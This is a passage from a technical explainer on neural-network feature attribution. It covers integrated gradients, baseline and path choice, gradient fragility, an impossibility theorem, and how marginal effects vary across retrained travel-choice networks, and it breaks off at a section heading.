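The scores therefore add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, a property called completeness. In the one-ReLU network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output.

The method also accounts for the 6 missing from the gradient × input total in the two-neuron network at (2, 1.5). The second hidden neuron is off for the first six-sevenths of the line from (0, 0), where the gradient is (3, −1.5), and on for the last seventh, where the gradient is (1, −3.5). The average gradient is about (2.71, −1.79), so the scores are 5.43 and −2.68, which add up to the logit of 2.75.

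Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With a baseline of zero and a single point at the input itself, the result is gradient × input. In the one-ReLU network, ten points give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the true value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the prediction, but this check can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out.

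The method has helped researchers find faults in networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. This led them to discover that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classifies questions, the scores showed that the name "charles" triggered the prediction of a yes-or-no answer.

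Completeness is one reason for the method's appeal. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it gives the size and sign of each score a meaning. But completeness constrains only the total of the scores. A method that assigned the whole change in output to the first feature in alphabetical order would also be complete. The baseline and the path determine how the total is divided among the features.

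### Choosing a baseline

In the two-neuron network, changing the baseline can change the sign of a score. The contribution of x₁ at (2, 1.5) is 5.43 with a baseline of (0, 0), 2.33 with (1, 1), and −1 with (3, 1.5). All three scores are correct, and the last is negative because lowering x₁ from 3 to 2 lowers the logit.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a zero vector in place of each word's numerical representation. A score near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the altered microscope.

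Sturmfels and colleagues show why zero can be a bad baseline in a medical model. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information. If a patient's record did contain a zero, the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be zero, and the method would give that reading no importance despite the danger it indicates. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the object in the picture is black.

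They consider several alternatives for images, each with its own drawback:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the input | It contains a lot of information about the input, so it does not represent absence |
| A blurred copy of the input | It favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the input by chance and get scores near zero |

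Averaging over many baselines reduces the problem of chance matches. Expected gradients average over examples from a chosen distribution, often the training data. For a hospital model, this means comparing a patient with other patients instead of with a row of zeros. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that a version of completeness still holds, in which the scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction.

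The analyst still has to choose the distribution. Comparing a patient with all patients answers a different question from comparing the patient with others of the same age. For images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that expected gradients often overstate the importance of irrelevant background. The method may be at fault, but a network can also rely on the background, and the attribution map alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

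### Choosing a path

Attributions depend on the path whenever features interact. For f = x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½. If x₁ changes first, f stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₂ gets the full 1 when it changes. The reverse order gives x₁ the full 1. The attributions sum to 1 on every path, because completeness makes their total equal the difference in f between the endpoints.

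Averaging each feature's credit over all the orders in which the features could change gives Shapley values, another common attribution method. For the product above, this again gives ½ each, but Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree. Suppose a bakery's sales are min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the number of loaves and x₂ the number of customers, both in hundreds. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because the number of loaves limits sales all along the straight line. Shapley values give ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

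Integrated gradients can also be unstable, as this example shows. If the number of customers drops from just above 100 to just below it, all the credit jumps from the loaves to the customers, while sales hardly change. At exactly 100 of each, the straight line runs along the kink where the two inputs are equal. The derivative does not exist anywhere on that line, so the scores depend on how the software breaks ties. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a small change in the input cannot cause such a jump if the model's gradient changes gradually, but this guarantee does not cover models with ReLU or maximum operations.

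The main argument for the straight line is mathematical. Sundararajan and colleagues list several conditions besides completeness:

- A feature that the function does not use gets a score of zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" states that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness, and the requirement that features with no effect on the output get zero attribution. It cites a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project. It then argues that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

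Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the first step. The economic theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so its features need negative scores, and the theorem does not apply. Once negative scores are allowed, paths that double back satisfy the same conditions. For x₁x₂, one such path goes around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then follows the straight line to (1, 1). It gives x₁ a score of −½ and x₂ a score of 1½, although raising x₁ never lowers the product on this square.

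An extra condition rules out such paths: if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input, no score may be negative. Even then, Lundstrom and colleagues prove only that the method must be some average over paths that never double back. The straight line is one such path. They also note earlier work showing that other single paths treat interchangeable features equally. For example, if a path moves features with larger changes later, two interchangeable features with the same values still move together and get equal scores.

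Other researchers choose a path for practical reasons. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, change the least important pixels first. Their map for a photograph of a flower pot has less noise outside the pot than the straight-line map. A cleaner map is easier to read, but this does not establish that its division of credit is more faithful. (Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input can also produce cleaner maps.)

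Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They identify five choices that may be hidden in a method:

| Choice | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Value function | What the model predicts when some features are absent |
| Reference | What the input is compared with |
| Path | How the input gets from the reference to its actual values |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby |
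| Conservation rule | How a score is passed backward through the layers |

They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. This explains many disagreements and is a good reason to report the baseline, the path and the exact output being explained. But it does not help a reader who has no particular baseline in mind, and who will probably take the scores as "the importance of each feature" even though they depend partly on the choice of baseline.

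Some of the survey's mathematical summaries are wrong. One passage lists the plain gradient as satisfying the sensitivity condition, but the one-ReLU network is a counterexample. The survey also marks integrated gradients as continuous, which the bakery example disproves. It says gradient × input is complete only for linear models, but the products also sum to the output for any ReLU network without bias terms.

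### Forward marginal effects

A simpler remedy is to choose a realistic change and measure what it does. Scholbeck and colleagues define the forward marginal effect of changing feature j by a step h as

FMEⱼ(x, h) = f(x with xⱼ + h) − f(x)

For the word in the film review, this gives 0.76, the actual change. It gives the same answer in any units as long as the analyst converts the step too, since a step of 1 kilogram has the same effect as 1,000 grams. It also works for decision trees, whose predictions change only at a few thresholds. Their derivative is nearly always zero, but a large enough step crosses a threshold.

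Changing several features together can have an effect that changing each one alone does not. For the function x₁x₂ at (0, 0), raising either input alone by 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both by 1 increases it to 1.

The table compares four methods on the examples above. Each pair gives the scores of x₁ and x₂, and the last column gives the forward marginal effect of setting one feature to zero.

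| Model and input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients from zero | Effect of setting the feature to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁x₂ at (2, 100) | 100, 2 | 200, 200 | 100, 100 | −200, −200 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Two-neuron logit at (2, 1.5) | 1, −3.5 | 2, −5.25 | 5.43, −2.68 | −2.75, 3.25 |

For the bakery, the first three methods all give the customers a score of 0, even though the bakery would sell nothing without customers. Integrated gradients are complete here, but they do not show what happens when a feature is removed.

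The main difficulty with forward marginal effects is choosing the step. At x = 2 in the one-ReLU network, lowering x by half a unit does not change the output, but lowering it by two units lowers the output by 1. Scholbeck and colleagues say that the question should determine the step, so a question about the effect of one more kilogram of body weight calls for a step of one kilogram. Where the question does not suggest a step, they mention one standard deviation as an option, which makes the step depend on how much the feature varies in the dataset.

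A large step can also move a point outside the model's training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on data following y = x² plus noise, with x between −5 and 5. A step of 1 moved any point above 4 outside that range, and the resulting effects were erratic. They recommend shortening such steps or leaving out those points. With many features, it is harder to judge whether a step leaves the training data, because a combination can be unrealistic even when each value is ordinary. For example, a step might add five rooms to a house without adding floor space.

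Forward effects also suit tabular data better than images, because each effect requires another run of the model and the effect of changing a single pixel is rarely useful to know.

### Measuring non-linearity

A forward marginal effect is exact for the chosen step, but it does not show how the function changes within that step. For example, one test function used by Scholbeck and colleagues is 5 sin(2x) for positive x. Starting from x = 1, a step of 2 lowers the function by 5.9, but a step of 1 lowers it by 8.3, because the function falls and then partly recovers.

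To warn readers about such cases, they compare the function with a straight line between the start and the end of the step. Their non-linearity measure is

NLM = 1 − (squared distance from the straight line) / (squared distance from the function's own mean)

with both distances integrated along the step. A value of 1 means that the function is exactly linear there, so half the step has half the effect. A value below 0 means that a constant, the mean, fits better than the line. For the one-ReLU network between 0 and 2, the squared distances average 1/12 and 5/48, so the measure is 0.2.

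The derivative at the starting point can be a poor guide even when the measure is high. For the film-review function sigmoid(−2 + 4d), the measure between d = 0 and d = 1 is about 0.99. The curve stays close to the straight line, but its slope at either end is 0.42, compared with 0.76 for the line.

### Averages over subgroups

Scholbeck and colleagues argue against summarising a non-linear model with a single average marginal effect, because effects vary between observations. Even when positive and negative effects do not cancel, the average may describe few observations. They propose dividing the data into subgroups with similar effects and reporting an average for each. A decision tree finds the subgroups by splitting on the features so that the effects within each group vary as little as possible.

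In a model of median house values in districts of Boston, one more room per home raised the predicted value by $5,430 on average, but the standard deviation of the effect was 68% of that average. In a subgroup of 113 districts, with relatively few rooms per home and a small share of residents whom the dataset classes as lower-status, the average was $6,790 and the standard deviation was 31% of it. The effects in this subgroup were also nearly linear, with an average non-linearity measure of 0.93.

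Subgroup averages are more informative than the overall average, but the subgroups may be unstable. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. They use a type of tree that splits only where a statistical test finds a significant difference, which should reduce this instability. They also give confidence intervals for the averages. These intervals reflect how much the effects vary within a subgroup and how many observations it contains, but not the uncertainty from training the model or from choosing the subgroups with the same data.

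In another example with the Boston data, Scholbeck and colleagues lower each district's crime rate by five percentage points. They suggest that local authorities might want to know how such a drop, perhaps due to a larger police force, would affect the housing market. The predicted house value rises considerably for most districts. These are exact changes in the model's predictions, but the authorities would need the causal effect of policing on prices. A model can predict higher prices in districts with little crime partly because wealthier people live there, and hiring more police would not make a district's residents wealthier.

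## Why accurate predictions do not fix the gradient

Training adjusts a network until its predictions are close to the right answers on the training examples, but it usually does not directly constrain the network's gradient around those examples. Accuracy tests do not measure the gradient either. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same predictions and have unrelated gradients.

### A small ripple with steep slopes

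Take any model f of a single input and add a fine ripple:

g(x) = f(x) + ε · sin(x/ε²)

A sine never exceeds 1 in size, so the two models' predictions differ by at most ε. The derivative of the ripple is

ε · (1/ε²) · cos(x/ε²) = cos(x/ε²)/ε

which can be as large as 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the ripple changes predictions by at most 0.01 and derivatives by up to 100. With ε = 0.001, the figures are 0.001 and 1,000, so the derivatives move further apart as the predictions get closer.

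Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that attributions should be continuous in the model, meaning that if one model's predictions approach another's everywhere, its attributions should approach the other's too. Gradients fail this condition, but forward marginal effects meet it because the ripple can change the difference between two predictions by at most 2ε, or 0.02.

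Integrated gradients are safe with only one input, because the score then equals the change in the prediction from the baseline, but they can fail with two. Suppose the ripple is ε · sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε²), the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The two inputs are equal along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the cosine in the ripple's gradient is always 1 and the average gradient is (1/ε, −1/ε). With ε = 0.01, the ripple adds 100 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 100 from the score of x₂. These changes cancel, so the completeness check would not detect them.

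*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for tabular data. It considers a user who knows the model's function class and sees its prediction at one point. An explanation is informative if it rules out some behaviour on other data that the prediction alone would allow. For linear functions the gradient is informative, because the prediction and gradient at one point determine the whole function. If the functions may also have tiny ripples, the gradient is uninformative, because for any predictions the model could make at finitely many other points, some function in the class makes the same predictions there and has the given gradient at the explained point.

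Gradients at any finite number of points do not help either, even with a limit on how steep the function can be. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there is also a known limit on how fast the gradient can change.

These proofs concern what a user can rule out with certainty. A user with good reason to think fine ripples are unlikely could still learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work.

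### Directions in which the data never vary

In the second construction, two columns of a dataset contain the same temperature reading, so x₁ = x₂ in every row. The three linear models below therefore make identical predictions on all the data.

| Model | Prediction at (20, 20) | Gradient | Effect of raising both readings by 1 | Prediction at (20, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 20 | (1, 0) | 1 | 20 |
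| x₂ | 20 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 20 | (5, −4) | 1 | 100 |

More data in which x₁ = x₂ cannot distinguish these models, because their predictions differ only where x₁ ≠ x₂. The data do determine the derivative along the direction (1, 1), in which both readings rise together. This derivative is the sum of the gradient's two components, and it equals 1 for every model.

Each gradient accurately describes its own model. If the second sensor failed and recorded 0, the third model would predict 100, and you could foresee that from its gradient. But it would be wrong to conclude from the −4 that warmth lowers the outcome.

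Finite steps do not solve this problem. Raising x₁ alone by one degree changes the three predictions by 1, 0 and 5. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give (20, 0), (0, 20) and (100, −80), and each pair adds up to 20.

The same freedom exists when the data lie on a curved surface instead of a line. Researchers call the thin region of input space that contains real data the data manifold. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from differential geometry that a function known only on such a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any derivatives at right angles to the surface. If photographs with 150,528 inputs could vary in only 100 independent ways around a given image, the data would leave the derivative free in the other 150,428 directions.

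One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary. This gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three temperature models. The result is stable, but it describes how the output changes when both readings change together and doesn't show which column the model uses. The method also requires knowing the directions of variation, which are much harder to find for photographs than for two identical columns.

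SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, also has trouble with such data. Its usual version replaces some features with values from other cases, which creates combinations that never occur, such as a first reading of 20 with a second of 5. Günther and colleagues show that when all the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, SHAP can be completely uninformative even for simple functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. The scores depend on predictions away from the diagonal, which can take almost any value without affecting predictions on real data.

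Exact duplicates are rare, but correlated features are common and can cause nearly the same problem. If the two readings never differ by more than 0.001, the models x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ never differ by more than 0.004 on the data.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a Lean-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, or correlated with each other. A complete ranking has no ties. Suppose that one good model relies more on x₁ and another relies more on x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that puts the same feature first for both models is unfaithful to one of them. They propose averaging the scores over many trained models and accepting ties.

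How much this matters in practice depends on whether training produces such different models. Training can produce large differences. In networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity, *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from different random seeds.

### The same function added to every logit

The third construction applies to classifiers that have one logit per class and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

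pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that this number can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient and leaves every prediction unchanged.

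Suppose a classifier has the logits x₁ for "cat" and −x₁ for "dog". Adding 10x₂ to both changes the gradient of the cat logit from (1, 0) to (1, 10). The second input now appears ten times as important as the first, although it never affects the probabilities. The three temperature models, by contrast, would give different predictions if the readings were unequal.

Many saliency maps use the gradient of a logit, including those of Simonyan and colleagues. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against this. (They suggest that logit gradients often look orderly because the logits also contain a rough model of what the images in each class look like.)

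The problem disappears if the analyst differentiates something that depends only on the probabilities. One option is the log-probability, which is the training loss with its sign reversed. Its gradient is

∇log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

Adding ∇g to every ∇z adds ∇g once to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, once to the second, so it cancels. Adding g also leaves the gradients of the probability itself and of the difference between two logits unchanged. In the example, the cat logit minus the dog logit is 2x₁ both before and after the change. A classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid does not have this problem, because the probability determines the logit.

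The gradients of the probability and the loss shrink towards zero when the network is very confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate the loss gradient. The gradient of a difference between two logits does not shrink in this way, but the analyst has to choose a class for comparison and explain, for example, why the network predicted "cat" instead of "dog".

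None of these choices prevents the first two problems, because ripples and duplicate features can change the probabilities themselves. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a low-amplitude, high-frequency sine wave to the loss hardly changes the loss but can greatly change its gradient. Likewise, two classifiers whose logit differences are x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ give the same probabilities whenever x₁ = x₂, but their gradients differ. The table compares the constructions.

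| Construction | Where the predictions agree | Can the logit gradient change? | Can the probability gradient change? | Can the effect of a finite step in one input change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple with ε = 0.01 | Everywhere, to within 0.01 | Yes | Yes | By at most 0.02 |
| Duplicate features | Exactly, but only where x₁ = x₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same function added to every logit | Exactly, everywhere | Yes | No | Not if measured in probabilities |

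### Curvature and small changes in the input

The constructions above compare different models. The gradient of a single model can also change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, explain this with a first-order approximation. If the input changes by a small vector δ, then

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. These measure how quickly the slopes change, which is the function's curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The ripple with ε = 0.01 has a second derivative of up to 1/ε³, or one million. Moving x by about 0.0003 can change the ripple's slope from 100 to −100.

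In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries. The two-neuron network from the first section has a boundary where x₁ + x₂ = 3. Moving from (1.5, 1.49) to (1.5, 1.51) crosses this boundary and lowers the logit by only 0.05. But the gradient changes from (3, −1.5) to (1, −3.5), so the input with the larger effect switches from x₁ to x₂.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that networks with many inputs are especially fragile, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change inside the network. They illustrate this with a single unit, f = q(w·x), where q is a non-linear function such as a sigmoid. But changing the input to this unit scales every component of the gradient by the same factor, so the relative importance of the inputs stays the same. Their ranking can change only if there are at least two units, as in the network above.

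They also added a small amount of random noise to 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest scores stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from gradients, integrated gradients or a related method called DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the maps changed little, though, and the overlap was still above the roughly 2% that two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share in a 224 by 224 image.

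Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradients are correct before and after such a change. The network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs. A reader who assumes that similar images have similar explanations therefore makes an assumption about the network's curvature.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, give a limit on how much the gradient's direction can change between two inputs with the same output. All inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby points p and q on the surface,

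‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the area and d is the distance along the surface. On a circle with a radius of 1 metre, moving 1 centimetre turns the perpendicular by about half a degree. On a circle with a radius of 1 centimetre, the same move turns it by 57 degrees. The distance along a strongly curved surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images can look alike and still be far apart in this sense.

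The bound requires a smooth network, since the curvature at a ReLU kink is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off the kink. A smaller β gives a rounder curve and a lower bound. They suggest computing explanations from a smoothed copy of the network with β around 1, which they found made them much more stable. However, the smoothed gradient belongs to the copy, not the network that made the prediction. If the original has sharp kinks at the input, the more stable explanation can be less faithful.

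### Deliberately altered explanations

High curvature also lets people change an explanation on purpose. Dombrowski and colleagues made barely visible changes to images so that the explanations resembled ones chosen in advance. In one example, the explanation for a picture of a dog came to look like the one for a picture of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods and four network architectures. The predicted classes stayed the same, and the networks' outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

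A developer could alter the model instead of the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* argues that a developer can train a model to have misleading explanations without changing its predictions on real data, because the model's behavior can still change away from the data manifold. A lender that supplied both a credit model and its gradients could in principle make a sensitive feature appear unimportant, and an outsider who saw only ordinary predictions and explanations might not notice.

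### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

The gradient describes the model only near the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP try to avoid this limitation by comparing the input with a baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this comparison can make a method useless for questions about what the model does near the input.

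Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Complete methods give scores that add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, linear methods treat each function as a separate model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem as being about a conflict between the two properties. The survey by Sarpong and Commey also misdescribes the theorem, as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

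A model with a single feature illustrates the idea of the proof. A complete method must give that feature a score of f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. The table shows three such models at x = 1, with a baseline of 0.

| Model between 0 and 1 | Score from any complete method | Derivative at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| 5 − 9x up to x = 0.5, then x | −4 | 1 |

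The first two models have the same score, but one rises near x = 1 and the other falls. The first and third are identical near x = 1, but their scores have opposite signs. The score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be unrelated to its behaviour near the input.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around x and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the model class is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

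Now suppose that a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model rises or falls near x. Let a be the user's chance of answering correctly for the least favourable rising model, and b the chance for the least favourable falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

a + b ≤ 1

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives a = b = ½, which reaches this limit. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. It describes the worst case over all models in the class, so a user might still do better on the networks that training usually produces.

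Beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, a complete method's score can have the opposite sign to the derivative for more than a quarter of these models. For example, the signs differ for about 31% of them when n = 2 and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The rate depends heavily on the baseline, and is only about 1% with a single baseline point near 0.87.

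They then tested small trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and another was to tell if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed individual pixels, so the maps may still identify important regions.

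### What remains possible

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. In the table above, they correctly distinguish the rising model from the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients can always be used to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. This is true for any one differentiable model, but the size required depends on the model. For any fixed neighbourhood of x, some differentiable function has a zero gradient at x and still changes a great deal within it.

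Limiting a function's curvature limits the error in the changes its gradient predicts. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the error over a step h is at most M·h²/2. With M = 1 and a step of 0.1, the error is at most 0.005. For the ripple with ε = 0.01, M is a million, so the bound for the same step is 5,000, which is too large to be useful. This agrees with Günther and colleagues' finding that gradients are informative when they can change only slowly.

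The model's curvature also sets a limit on how far some more elaborate methods can differ from gradient × input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method is complete and linear, gives unused features a score of zero, and has scores that change only in proportion to changes in the model, then those scores equal gradient × (input − baseline) plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder is proportional to the curvature and to the number of features, so it barely constrains the scores for a strongly curved network with 150,528 inputs. The two-input ripple shows that integrated gradients do not meet the proportionality condition in general.

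Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose building attributions from weighted averages of predictions instead of derivatives. One such score for x₁ is the average prediction with x₁ held fixed while the other inputs vary. A ripple can change this score by at most ε, but with duplicate features the score still differs between the three models. If both temperature readings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and x₂ varies evenly over that range, the models' scores for x₁ = 0.8 are 0.8, 0.5 and 2.

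The most direct alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01, and the output can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature. If the output does move by 0.01 somewhere, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. Twenty runs at random points in that range would then have about a 99% chance of detecting a difference. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can change together. For a similar question about ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs give a chance above 90%.

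They also recommend designing methods for a specific task. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, say that their method does this for the internal parts of language models. It learns an order in which to keep those parts, optimizing a loss that the user chooses. Only the order matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore have no meaningful total for completeness to constrain, and the theorem does not apply to the method. The learned order could still be wrong, so it has to be tested on the task.

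## Marginal effects from networks trained repeatedly on the same data

The constructions in the previous section prove that two networks can make nearly the same predictions and have very different gradients, but they do not show whether ordinary training produces such networks. One way to find out is to train a network many times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and compare the marginal effects.

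Transport researchers use marginal effects to answer practical questions, such as how many drivers a planned road toll would move onto the bus. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, used a survey from Singapore in which 2,073 people each said how they would travel in seven imagined situations. They kept 8,418 answers in which all five options were available: walking, public transit, ride-hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle. The model had 25 inputs, such as the cost and duration of each option and the traveller's age and income.

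They trained networks on 5,050 of the answers with 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers. The most accurate network had five hidden layers, and they retrained it 100 times on the same answers. For comparison, they fitted a multinomial logit, the standard model in this field, which has one best set of coefficients and so gives the same result on every run. The five-layer networks were on average 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the logit.

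### Elasticities and the value of time

Both kinds of model give each option k a utility, which plays the role of a logit, and use the softmax function to turn the utilities into probabilities sₖ. In the multinomial logit each utility is a weighted sum of inputs, and in the network it can be any function the layers can represent. Three quantities that planners use come from the derivatives of sₖ:

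| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability derivative | ∂sₖ/∂xⱼ |
| Elasticity | (∂sₖ/∂xⱼ) · (xⱼ/sₖ) |
| Value of time | (∂sₖ/∂time) / (∂sₖ/∂cost) |

An elasticity is a marginal effect expressed in percentages. If the elasticity of transit use with respect to the fare is −0.5, raising the fare by 1% lowers the probability of taking transit by about 0.5% of its current value.

The value of time is the amount of money that matters as much to a traveller as an hour saved. Suppose an extra minute in the car lowers the probability of driving by 1 percentage point, and an extra dollar lowers it by 2 points. A minute is then worth the ratio of the two effects, or 50 cents, and an hour is worth $30. (Wang and colleagues write the ratio with a minus sign, which is correct if the second input is money kept instead of money spent.) In a simple logit, the value of time is the ratio of two coefficients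 and so is the same for everyone, but in a network it can differ for every traveller. This is attractive because some people are in more of a hurry than others.

### Similar accuracy, different curves

Wang and colleagues compared the 100 networks by varying the cost of driving while holding every other input at its average. Three of the networks had accuracies of 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6%, but their predicted probabilities of driving changed with cost in very different ways. In the first, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In the third, the probability rose steeply once driving cost more than $25.

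The paper also gives the first network's steepest slope as about 6.5 percentage points per dollar, and attributes the mismatch with the curve to the difference between arc and point elasticities. That difference does not explain the mismatch, because a fall of 88.8 points over $2 averages 44.4 points per dollar, and the steepest slope must be at least as steep as the average. The 6.5 may be a unit error, or the calculation may have missed the steepest part of the curve.

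The elasticities varied a great deal between runs, while the predicted share of drivers hardly varied:

| Quantity | Mean over 100 runs | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of drivers (true share 44.5%) | 46.9% | 1.8 points |
| Elasticity of driving to its own cost | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Elasticity of walking to walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 |
| Elasticity of public transit to its own cost | −4.3 | 9.6 |
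| Elasticity of walking to the cost of ride-hailing | −2.4 | 7.6 |

The average elasticity of transit use with respect to its own cost is −4.3, which at least has the right sign. But if the elasticities from the runs were normally distributed, about a third would be positive, implying that higher fares attract passengers. An analyst who trained the network only once could easily have got a positive elasticity.

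The values of time were also mixed. In one run, the median traveller valued an hour at $26.8 in the training data and $27.8 in the test data. Wang and colleagues find this plausible because it is close to the average American wage, but the travellers were in Singapore, and the range the paper treats as reasonable is wide, from about $6 to $70. In the same run, a sizeable portion of travellers had a negative value of time, implying that they would pay to make the trip longer. Across the 100 runs, the value of time varied widely and was sometimes negative.

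### Settings, seeds and irregular slopes

Wang and colleagues trace these problems to three causes, which need different remedies.

One problem is that the marginal effects are sensitive to hyperparameters. Some of the 100 combinations tested produced networks whose predicted probability of driving did not change with cost. Choosing the combination that predicts held-out answers best avoids many of these failures.

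The data also do not determine a unique network, which statisticians call non-identification. Training searches for weights with a low error, and in a deep network many different sets of weights are about equally good. The starting weights determine which set training finds. The standard deviations in the table above measure this effect alone, since the data and the settings were the same in every run.

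The last is local irregularity. Even within a single network, the slope can be extremely steep over a short range or have the wrong sign, usually where there are few observations. This makes individual values of time erratic, because each is one slope divided by another. If an extra minute lowers the probability by 1 point and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.1 points, an hour is worth $600. If the extra dollar instead raises the probability by 0.1 points, the value is −$600. Both values are absurd, and a change of only 0.2 points in the effect of a dollar separates them.

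### Why averages are more reliable

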